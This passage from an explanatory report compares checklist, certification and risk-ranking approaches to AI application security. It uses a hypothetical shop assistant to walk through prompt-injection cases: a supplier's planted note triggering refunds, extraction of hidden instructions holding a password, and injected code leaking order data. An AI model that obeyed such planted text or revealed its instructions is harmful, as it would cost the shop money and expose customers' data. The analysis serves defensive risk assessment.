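AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and it acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance. It says that certificates should never replace a company's own judgement, and that dependence on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If its tests missed a type of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it.

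The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, described in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, has a much lower entry point. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire about its own service and publishes the result in a public registry. To earn a badge, it can also have the Alliance score the answers with an AI system, which analyses the answers rather than the service itself. Level 2 requires an outside audit, so a buyer needs to know which level a listing has reached.

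### What auditors and buyers can compare

An auditor can check whether staff approve large refunds by requesting one for $500, and another auditor who did the same would almost certainly get the same answer. An auditor can't test the refund tool's likelihood score of 6.375 this way. They can check the arithmetic and ask why the motive score is 9, but no quick test would show that it should have been 6.

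This is probably the strongest argument for checklists when someone outside the team must rely on the result. A retailer choosing between two vendors' support assistants could compare their answers to the same 320 questions. It would learn much less from the vendors' own risk rankings, because each vendor would have scored different threats using its own assumptions about attackers and losses. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the matrix as relevant to procurement and audit teams, among others.

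Comparing results requires a shared testing method as well as a shared list. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency credited the test specification for the earlier standard on internet-connected devices with making results comparable. Vendors certified under different standards are much harder to compare. For example, the shop could cap refunds at $50 and satisfy AIUC-1, in which human approval is a supplementary control, but still fail Aona AI's item on payments.

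The wording of a requirement also matters. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No known measure stops every prompt injection, so an auditor who read this literally would have to fail every application built on a language model. In practice, the auditor has to decide how much resistance is enough, which brings back much of the judgement the checklist was supposed to remove.

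A determined team can also game a checklist. The shop's managers might leave the refund tool out of scope, or argue that a $200 refund isn't a "high-impact" action. These moves are easier to spot than a slightly lower motive score, because a reviewer can see that a tool is missing or that someone marked an item as not applicable. Self-assessment is a bigger problem, since a company can give a false answer if nobody asks for evidence.

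### The support assistant against six requirements

The table applies four of ETSI's requirements and two of Aona AI's items to the shop. Two assumptions about the shop are new: it has no disclosure policy and no staff training.

| Requirement | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system has only the permissions on other systems that it needs | ETSI | Fail: the lookup tool can fetch any customer's order |
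| The hidden instructions contain no passwords | Aona AI | Fail: they contain the database password |
| A person approves payments | Aona AI | Fail: the refund tool pays any amount by itself |
| The operator logs system and user actions | ETSI | Pass: the shop keeps logs |
| The organisation publishes a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | ETSI | Fail: the shop has no such policy |
| All staff keep up with AI security threats | ETSI | Fail: warehouse staff get no training on this |

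A ranking could easily overlook the missing disclosure policy. The shop's team would list threats to each of the assistant's eight components, and the lack of a contact address isn't a threat to any one of them. But a customer who mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address may want to warn the shop. Without an obvious way to do so, the customer may give up, leaving the fault open until an attacker finds it. The shop could set up a web page and a monitored mailbox for such reports in an afternoon.

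The staff requirement looks like a poor use of time. If 40 warehouse workers each spent half an hour on it every quarter, the shop would use 80 hours a year, about half the hours in the developer's month. These workers never touch the assistant, and an attacker doesn't need their help to reach it. A short newsletter would take less time and might satisfy an auditor, but it would hardly make a false refund less likely.

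The pass is also misleading. The shop keeps logs, but nobody reads them, so both tools scored 8 out of 9 for intrusion detection under OWASP's method. ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them, so the required part of the checklist missed a weakness that the risk ranking caught.

### Ageing lists and unequal risks

A checklist reflects what its writers knew when they wrote it. EN 304 223 took about 20 months to go from the UK code to the deadline for national adoption. None of its provisions mentions agents, although the one on permissions clearly applies to them. Aona AI's template follows the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, which OWASP replaced in August 2026. The new edition widened the category on hidden instructions to include tool descriptions, and the template has no item on whether outsiders can extract tool descriptions.

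Frequent revision is the obvious way to keep a fixed checklist current. AIUC updates its standard every quarter and has retired two requirements by merging them into others. The Alliance's matrix grew from 243 control objectives to 247 within about a year. Pass-or-fail items also remain valid through some changes. For example, a password in the hidden instructions is still a failure if OWASP reorders its categories.

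Revisions make comparison harder, though. Bregkou described the comparison between the matrix and AIUC-1 on 14 July 2026, and AIUC released a new version of its standard the next day. A buyer comparing two certificates has to check which version each was issued under.

Systems change as well as lists, so a certificate from March gives little assurance about a tool that the shop added in May. ETSI (2026) acknowledges that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. Simple requirements suit this approach. For example, a script could request an oversized refund in a test copy of the assistant every night and alert the developer if it went through. Judging whether a new supplier makes fraud more likely would be harder to automate.

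The other objection is that a checklist counts every item equally. A shop that passed 56 of 57 items might look nearly perfect, but the failed item could be the one about payments. Applicability rules partly address this by removing irrelevant requirements. For example, ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for model components they supply to others. The shop supplies none, so it can skip that requirement. OWASP's AISVS adds stricter requirements for systems with more at stake.

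Authors can also give items different weights. ETSI separates requirements from recommendations, and AIUC separates mandatory requirements from optional ones. But these weights reflect the authors' idea of a typical system. For the shop, ETSI's weights would put training for warehouse staff ahead of reading the refund tool's logs.

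## The case for a required minimum with ranking above it

A mixed approach makes a short checklist of duties binding on everyone and ranks the rest by local risk.

The required minimum is sometimes a set of controls, and each team uses its own ranking to decide what to add. It can also be a duty to fix every weakness of a certain kind, with a deadline that depends on the risk. In both cases, the minimum protects against a careless or dishonest ranking, and the ranking keeps teams from using up the budget on cheap but unimportant items.

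On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which sets risk-based deadlines for fixing software flaws. Civilian federal agencies must follow it, and CISA encourages everyone else to do the same. The directive covers software flaws in general, so it addresses only some of the weaknesses in an AI application.

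### Four questions about a software flaw

BOD 26-04 applies to flaws with a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reprints the directive, which sets a deadline for each asset (a piece of hardware or software) that contains such a flaw. The deadline depends on four questions:

- **Is the asset publicly exposed?** The answer is yes if untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
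- **Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?** CISA has kept this list of flaws that attackers are known to have used since 2021.
- **Can an attacker automate the exploit?** The answer is yes if software can reliably find targets, prepare the attack, deliver it and trigger the flaw.
- **Does the attacker gain partial or total control?** Knocking a service offline counts as partial. An exploit that reliably reveals login credentials counts as total.

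CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own asset is exposed. An agency in a hurry can't argue, as the shop's managers did, that attackers lack motive.

The deadlines come from a decision tree, in which each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a score. CISA based it on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the outcome for all 16 combinations:

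| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not exposed, not in KEV** | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Exposed, not in KEV** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Not exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| **Exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

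These are calendar days, and "next upgrade" means the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Triage is a forensic check for intruders, which matters because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anyone who has already used it to get in. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that an agency save evidence from the computer's memory before patching and complete a report within 72 hours of the flaw's entry in KEV.

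CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes must be fixed within three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. This matches the table exactly. With fewer attributes, the deadline depends on which ones the flaw has. A flaw with only a KEV entry must be fixed within 14 days, and one with only exposure or automation within 60. A flaw with only total control can wait until the next upgrade. The deadlines therefore depend much more on evidence of real attacks than on severity.

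Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, says that every flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog that gives attackers total control requires triage as well as a fix within three days. But the table allows 14 days if the asset is internal and attackers can't automate the exploit.

The deadline period starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV or when the agency finds it on an asset and records it in a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. Taking a server off the internet can lengthen the deadline, and a new KEV entry can shorten it.

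### Two flaws in AI software

Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in the AI agent-building tool Langflow, within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit it on 18 March 2026, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on 25 March.

Suppose the new deadlines had applied then, and that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control. An agency with Langflow on a public server would have had three days to fix the flaw, even before it was added to KEV. If the agency had recorded the flaw on 18 March, it would have had until 21 March. If it hadn't noticed the flaw, the three days would have started on 25 March and ended on 28 March, ten days after the first recorded attempts. For an internal server, the agency would have had 60 days if the flaw was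 not yet in KEV, and three days, with triage, once it was.

The other flaw is a prompt injection in REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an entry in the vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes how a logged-in user can make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions. CISA rated the flaw as not automatable and as giving an attacker partial control. It recorded a demonstration of the exploit but no active attacks. If the flaw isn't in KEV, an agency has 60 days to fix it on a public server and can wait for the next upgrade on an internal one. If it is in KEV, the deadline is 14 days in both cases.

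### The directives that BOD 26-04 replaced

BOD 19-02, issued in 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones in systems that anyone could reach from the internet. It relied mainly on CVSS severity scores, as DePinto and Wang explain in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*.

BOD 22-01, issued in 2021, created the KEV catalogue and was closer to a fixed checklist. An agency had to fix every flaw in the catalogue, wherever it occurred. Tenable gives the usual deadlines as 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones, with no option to defer. CISA sometimes set shorter deadlines, which Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, calls "always a little mysterious" in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). With the new table, the reasons for a shorter deadline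 are public.

CISA justifies the change by arguing that defenders are falling behind while attackers speed up. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports figures CISA took from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA also says that AI helps attackers find flaws and automate attacks, leaving less time to patch.

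Its answer is to fix a few flaws very quickly and let many others wait. When CISA analysed the flaws at one large civilian agency, 1% needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single unnamed agency. It also measures only workload and does not show whether the deferred flaws would have led to breaches.

Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they comply. CISA was already setting very short deadlines. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

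### Whether prompt injection gets a deadline

The REMS case shows that a prompt injection can receive a CVE identifier and therefore a deadline. CIRCL lists 29 flaws under the weakness code for prompt injection. The true number is probably higher because some indirect injections may belong under other codes, according to the code's guidance.

But many prompt injections don't qualify as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. Under these rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique normally doesn't count, so a new phrasing that gets past a prompt filter would usually be excluded.

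A working group on AI within the CVE programme is trying to clarify which AI flaws should get a CVE identifier. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, the group's early view was that mere detection bypasses generally shouldn't get one, while injections that expose personal data, for example, can. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook on the subject and record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

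If a vendor sold the support assistant to many shops, the rules would probably apply to its weaknesses like this:

| Weakness | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool returns any customer's order | Yes | Attackers gain access they shouldn't have |
| Web page runs code from an answer | Yes | Attackers can act in another customer's browser |
| Supplier's note triggers a refund | Disputable | The harm is real, but the vendor could call it a bypass of an imperfect defence |
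| Refund tool pays without approval | Depends on the default setting | A surprising default should count, but a well-documented one may not |
| No limit on messages | Possibly | Flooding a service doesn't count, but lacking a common defence against it may |
| Package from an attacker | Depends on its origin | Purpose-built malware doesn't count, but a genuine product that someone altered may |

The shop built its own assistant, though, and nobody else needs to patch it, so its weaknesses would very probably never get identifiers. If a federal agency ran the same assistant, BOD 26-04 would set a deadline for fixing a catalogued flaw in one of the third-party packages, but not for fixing the kettle refund weakness.

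CISA acknowledges a similar limit inside government networks. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) quotes CISA's explanation that intruders there rely mostly on valid credentials and weak configurations, which agencies should address through other measures such as stronger login checks. An AI tool with too many permissions is also a configuration problem, so an organisation that patched every catalogued flaw on time could still have a refund tool that pays anyone.

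### The same questions at the shop

The shop could still use the four questions for weaknesses that have no identifiers, but it would have to answer all of them itself. It would also have to replace the KEV question with one asking whether it knows of any real attack. The answers below assume it knows of none.

| Weakness | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Yes | Yes, a script can try every order number | Total, counting access to all orders as full disclosure | 3 days |
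| Password in the hidden instructions | Yes | No, following CISA's answer for REMS | Total, because it reveals credentials | 14 days |
| Message channel | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Refund tool | Yes | No, each false refund needs a real order | Partial | 60 days |

The result is sensible for the lookup tool, which was also the worst risk under OWASP's method. It looks wrong for the refund tool. OWASP's business ratings made the refund tool high and the message channel low, but here the message channel ranks above the refund tool. CISA's fourth question is about control of software, and a fraudster can take the shop's money without controlling any software.

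The shop could change the question to cover money and customer data, although it would then need its own cut-off for a serious loss. Or it could keep the deadlines as outer limits and use its own ranking to decide what to fix sooner. BOD 26-04 allows this, because it requires agencies to fix each flaw as quickly as possible and no later than the deadline. The approval step costs only $2,000, so the developer could add it in the first week.

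### The EU AI Act and NIST's overlays

The EU's AI Act (2024) combines the two approaches in law. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Article 15 requires every such system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the system's security measures must address several named kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

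A provider therefore can't skip cybersecurity by ranking it as a low priority. But Article 15 sets no fixed threshold, and requires only measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. This minimum is much looser than a three-day deadline, and an auditor would have to judge what is "appropriate".

Under the Act's original text, both articles apply to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The shop's assistant isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so neither article would apply to it.

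NIST plans to vary the controls themselves by AI use case. Its general security catalogue already has baselines, which are sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system by adding, removing or rewording controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five AI use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

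The support assistant would fit the overlay for generative AI, and because it has a refund tool, the shop would probably need the overlay for single agents as well. These overlays would give the developer a more relevant starting list than a general baseline would, and the shop could then tailor it to its own risks.

### Choosing the thresholds

A decision table is itself a fixed rule. CISA's table does not include what an asset is used for, so two public servers with the same flaw get the same deadline, even if one holds tax records and the other a cafeteria menu. An agency can fix the tax server first, but only if its staff rank the two themselves.

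The deadlines are also a compromise. According to Federal News Network, Butera said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet that deadline. Attackers needed 20 hours to exploit Langflow, so an agency that meets the deadline may still be too late. CISA has promised to reassess the deadlines every year using data, which should help if it publishes the results.

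A small change to the rules can shorten many deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers without evidence to the contrary to assume that attackers can automate an exploit. In CISA's table, changing that answer from no to yes shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. For an exposed flaw that gives an attacker total control and isn't in KEV, the deadline falls from 14 days to three. FedRAMP's default seems prudent when AI is making automation easier, but it also increases the number of urgent fixes, which helps only if staff can keep up with them.

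Some people doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Beardsley also doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Cybersecurity Dive points out that vendors sometimes need more than three days to develop a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a critical system while it waits.

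Wiley Rein adds that the directive doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them in KEV. This is only partly fair, because the table sets a three-day deadline for the most dangerous exposed flaws even when they aren't in KEV. The criticism is stronger for less dangerous flaws, where an agency can still have a 60-day deadline during an active campaign because CISA hasn't yet confirmed an attack.

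Another criticism is that the table considers only one flaw on one asset at a time. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, objects that the table leaves out whether an attacker could reach such accounts through the asset. A team's own ranking could include this if the team looks beyond single components.

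Despite these problems, the table keeps the checklist's main advantage over a private ranking, because two agencies with the same facts get the same deadline.

### The need for accurate records

The table works only if an agency has accurate records of its systems. Suppose a public server has a flaw that isn't in KEV but lets attackers gain total control through an automated attack. The deadline for fixing it is three days. If the agency's records wrongly list the server as internal, the deadline becomes 60 days, which gives attackers 57 more days to find the flaw.

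Such errors are likely. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many agencies, including some large departments, have incomplete knowledge of their own assets. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the federal dashboard depends on agencies' updates, and that many agencies have blocked the addresses CISA uses to scan their systems.

BOD 26-04 is meant to correct this. Agencies must unblock CISA's scanners, confirm their public addresses every quarter, and continuously identify and label assets that outsiders can reach. They must treat an asset as exposed if any one method shows that it is. These duties apply to every agency regardless of its view of the risk, which makes sense because an agency can't rank a server that nobody has recorded.

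A loophole remains because the time limit for a flaw outside KEV starts only when the agency finds and records it. An agency that looks less carefully will have fewer deadlines to miss, so its compliance figures could look better than a more diligent agency's.

An AI application needs records that an ordinary inventory may not include. The shop's developer might list the document store as internal because customers can't open it. But if suppliers add their product notes through a website, people the shop has no reason to trust can add text to the model's input from anywhere. The record would have to show who can write to the store as well as who can read it.

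## How deployment changes which risks come first

Several facts about a deployment affect how serious a weakness is, including who can write to the document store, what data the assistant can read, which tools it can call and whether anyone checks what it does. If the shop ran the same assistant in three different ways, the developer would have a different problem to fix first in each.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that teams should rate the risk of a deployment instead of a model. They describe a deployment by its model, how the application builds the context (the text the model reads), the data it can reach, its tools, its authority to act, and human oversight.

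| | Staff version | Lookup version | Refund version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Employees only | Anyone | Anyone |
| Model | Same | Same | Same |
| Context | Question, retrieved text, and hidden instructions with no secrets | Adds order details and the database password | Adds the refund rules |
| Data | Help pages and suppliers' notes | Adds every customer's orders | Same as lookup version |
| Tools | None | Order lookup | Order lookup and refunds |
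| Authority | Answers questions | Also fetches any order | Also pays any amount |
| Oversight | Employees read each answer before helping a customer | Nobody checks answers or reads the logs | Nobody approves refunds either |

The refund version is the assistant from the earlier sections. The staff version has no database password in its hidden instructions because it never connects to the order database.

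### The same five risks in each version

Natanzi and Tang suggest five factors for setting priorities:

- **Exposure** is how many people, documents and channels can reach the system.
- **Feasibility** depends on the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs, and on whether the attack works repeatedly.
- **Impact** includes legal and reputational harm.
- **Defence maturity** is how well tested the controls are and how well they hold up against attackers who adapt.
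- **Observability** is whether the organisation can work out afterwards what happened.

They describe priority as a function of these five factors but don't specify the function, so a team has to weigh the factors itself. The order below is therefore a judgement, and another team could reasonably change some of it. Prompt injection is not listed because it is a way of causing several of these harms.

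| Risk | Staff version | Lookup version | Refund version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in an answer runs in the reader's browser | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The assistant invents a policy | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Someone extracts the hidden instructions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Someone sees a stranger's order | Joint 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone obtains a false refund | Joint 4 | 5 | 2 |

Outsiders can't open the staff version, but a supplier can still put code in a product note, and that code would run when an employee asked about the product. This risk comes first because, if the assistant is part of the shop's staff website, the code could use that employee's access to other pages. An invented policy is less serious because the employee may notice the mistake before repeating it to a customer. The hidden instructions contain nothing worth stealing, and the assistant can't reveal an order or pay a refund without the tools for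 it.

In the lookup version, all five risks change place:

- **A stranger's order** goes from joint fourth to first. The new tool and the customer data make the leak possible, and public exposure makes it likely, since anyone can type in order numbers.
- **The hidden instructions** go from third to second because they now contain a password and anyone can try to extract it. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this text and to keep credentials out of it. The risk stays below the lookup flaw because a thief would still need a way to connect to the database.
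- **Code in an answer** drops from first to third. It now runs in customers' browsers, and each customer can reach much less data than an employee can.
- **An invented policy** drops from second to fourth, although the risk itself has grown. Customers now see answers that no employee has checked, but two other risks have grown more.
- **A false refund** goes from joint fourth to fifth only because the other risk in the tie has moved up. It is still impossible.

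A risk can therefore drop in the ranking without becoming smaller. The developer who postponed work on invented policies in the staff version would have more reason to worry about them in the lookup version, even though they rank lower there.

In the refund version, false refunds rise from fifth to second because the assistant has a new tool and can use it without approval. Most of the rise comes from the lack of approval. Staff approval would prevent most of the expected losses, and false refunds would then probably come fourth. The password, code in answers and invented policies each drop one place as a result of the rise. Strangers' orders stay first, which agrees with the earlier result from OWASP's risk rating method.

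False refunds and the password are close. A shop that sold only cheap items might reasonably put the password second.

OWASP's general list has changed in a similar way. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition. Third place would still be much too high for the staff version, because that assistant has no tools to misuse.

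Limiting access to staff doesn't always make a system low-risk. Natanzi and Tang typically give a public chatbot without tools medium priority, and an internal assistant that searches private documents high priority. If the shop added salary records to the staff version's document store, employees might be able to see each other's pay. That risk would probably come first, even though the users and tools hadn't changed.

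### Ratings for whole deployments

Natanzi and Tang find that risks become most urgent when a deployment combines untrusted content, private data and external actions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a similar rule of thumb. The researcher Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which allows one injected prompt to make an agent leak the data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of these properties without human approval, but requires approval if it has all three.

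The lookup version arguably has all three properties in Meta's rule. It reads suppliers' notes and customers' orders, and because its web page runs code from answers, an attacker could plant a note that causes the page to send order details to another website. Under the rule, the shop would need human approval even before it added refunds. Fixing the web page would be cheaper and would remove that route for sending data out.

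Other schemes rate the whole agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions. In a hypothetical exercise, autonomous agents, including customer service agents that resolve tickets on their own, averaged 2.33 and fell in the high-risk tier. The refund version would probably fall in that tier too and need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

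*Recursive Governance* (2026) rates impact from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets a 1, one whose recommendations inform an important human decision gets a 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation gets a 10. It rates autonomy separately from 1 to 5. An agent gets a 3 if a person reviews its action logs daily and a 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The refund version would get a 5 for autonomy, which daily log review could lower to 3. Its impact is harder to rate, because it has write access without confirmation, but a $200 refund is far less serious than a bad trade at a bank.

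The impact score also needs the signatures of the business owner and the chief risk officer or a delegate. Such a rule might have made it harder for the shop's managers to lower an inconvenient score before the holidays.

In June 2026, OWASP published a maturity model that compares the type of agent with the quality of an organisation's oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) lists six types, from tools that employees adopt without permission to custom agents that a company builds itself. The shop built all three versions, so they would probably all count as custom agents. The model could help the shop judge whether its oversight is good enough for them, but it wouldn't distinguish the staff version from the refund version.

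These ratings help a company with fifty agents decide which to examine first, but they don't show the developer which weakness in an agent to fix first.

### How AIVSS works

*From Description to Score* (2025) describes CVSS as a measure of a flaw's intrinsic severity, not its risk in context. A rater can adjust some of its inputs to suit a deployment, as Moia and colleagues did, but none of them directly records whether a system acts without approval. OWASP designed AIVSS to add this kind of information. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

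The formula is:

**Score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M**

- **B** is the flaw's base score under CVSS version 4.0. OWASP doesn't allow scores from version 3.1, because the two versions measure impact differently.
- **F** is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1, so F can be at most 10.
- **T** is the threat multiplier. It is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97.
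- **M** is the mitigation factor. It is 1 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.

The rater starts with the CVSS score and adds part of the gap between it and 10, based on the agent's features. The rater then multiplies the result by the mitigation factor and rounds to one decimal place. A score of 9 or more is Critical, 7 to 8.9 is High, 4 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

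The next table shows OWASP's criteria for the lowest and highest score on each factor, with illustrative scores for the three versions.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Staff | Lookup | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live systems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Only structured commands control it | Ordinary language triggers tools | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
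| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Many signals drive its decisions | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts between sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles while running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
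| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with many agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **F** | | | **2.5** | **3** | **5** |

Suppose the missing review of suppliers' notes has a CVSS score of 5.3 in every version, a working exploit is public, and the shop has no mitigations. The flaw then scores 6.4 in the staff version, 6.7 in the lookup version and 7.6 in the refund version, where its severity rating becomes High.

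F hardly changes between the staff and lookup versions, even though the assistant has become public and can now fetch every customer's orders. None of the ten factors measures who can reach the agent or how sensitive its data is, and the lookup tool gets a 0 for tools because it is read-only. The CVSS score has to account for exposure and data sensitivity, so the shop should rate B again for each version. Reusing the staff version's 5.3 would miss most of what changed. OWASP similarly tells raters to consider every system a compromised agent could reach when they rate its impact.

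Evidence of real attacks also barely changes the score. If attackers began using the supplier-note flaw, T would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the score in the refund version from 7.6 to 7.7. In CISA's table of patching deadlines, by contrast, a known attack can shorten the deadline from 60 days to 14. OWASP defends its high default for T by arguing that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, and that AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. This seems reasonable for prompt injection, but it means that AIVSS scores a flaw almost the same whether attackers are already using it or merely could.

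Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used AIVSS to compare deployments of AP2, Google's protocol for shopping agents that pay on a user's behalf. They counted a deployment as a new type only if it exposed at least one threat that the existing types did not, which gave them five types. They scored 48 threats separately in each type where the threat applied. Eight threats scored High in at least one type, and the researchers demonstrated all eight on a testbed.

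One flaw's overall score rose from 6.3 to 6.7 between deployments, while its CVSS score stayed at 8.9. Aviv and colleagues used an older formula that averaged the CVSS score with the agent score, so the result could be lower than the CVSS score. In version 0.8, the agent's features can only raise the score, so the same flaw would get at least 8.9 before mitigation. That leaves at most 1.1 points for differences between deployments.

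### When AIVSS changes the order

A flaw with a lower CVSS score can overtake one with a higher score if it is in a more capable agent. Take a flaw with B = 7.5 in a simple assistant with F = 1, and another with B = 5.3 in a highly autonomous agent with F = 8. With T = 0.97 and M = 1, the scores are:

- 7.5 + 2.5 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 7.74, which rounds to 7.7
- 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 8.95, which rounds to 8.9

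The second score is 8.947 before rounding, so it rounds down to 8.9. CVSS alone would rate the first flaw High and the second Medium, but AIVSS ranks the second flaw higher.

Whether a team should act on this reversal is less clear. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores give an order but don't measure distances, so teams shouldn't average them or use decimals to rank flaws within a severity band. Both flaws are now High, so OWASP would treat them as equally urgent. But if one more factor rose by half a point in the autonomous agent, the second flaw would score 9.2 and become Critical.

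F, T and M must differ between flaws for the order to change at all. If they are the same, the formula can be rearranged as:

**Score = M × (10 − (10 − B) × (1 − F/10 × T))**

The difference between two scores is then the difference between their CVSS scores multiplied by M × (1 − F/10 × T). This multiplier is positive except when F = 10 and T = 1, when every flaw gets the same score. Otherwise, the flaw with the higher CVSS score stays ahead, apart from ties caused by rounding, but the gap shrinks. In the refund version, where F = 5, flaws with CVSS scores of 7.5 and 5.3 would get 8.7 and 7.6, so the gap falls from 2.2 points to about 1.1.

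If F describes the agent as a whole, every flaw in the refund version has F = 5, and AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS unless their threat or mitigation values differ. A developer with only one application would therefore get almost the same list from CVSS with less work. AIVSS would be more useful for comparing flaws across several agents.

OWASP isn't consistent about whether F describes the agent or the flaw. It tells raters to assess the system, but also to score the factors for each vulnerability. In its example of a malicious software library, it scores the language factor 0 because ordinary language plays no part in the attack. If raters score each flaw separately, two flaws in the same agent can have different values of F, which can change their order. But raters must then decide which of the agent's features matter for each flaw.

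OWASP says that AIVSS can "significantly reshuffle" the order given by CVSS. Its own ten examples, one for each of its main agent risks, show very little of this:

| Example | CVSS | F | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
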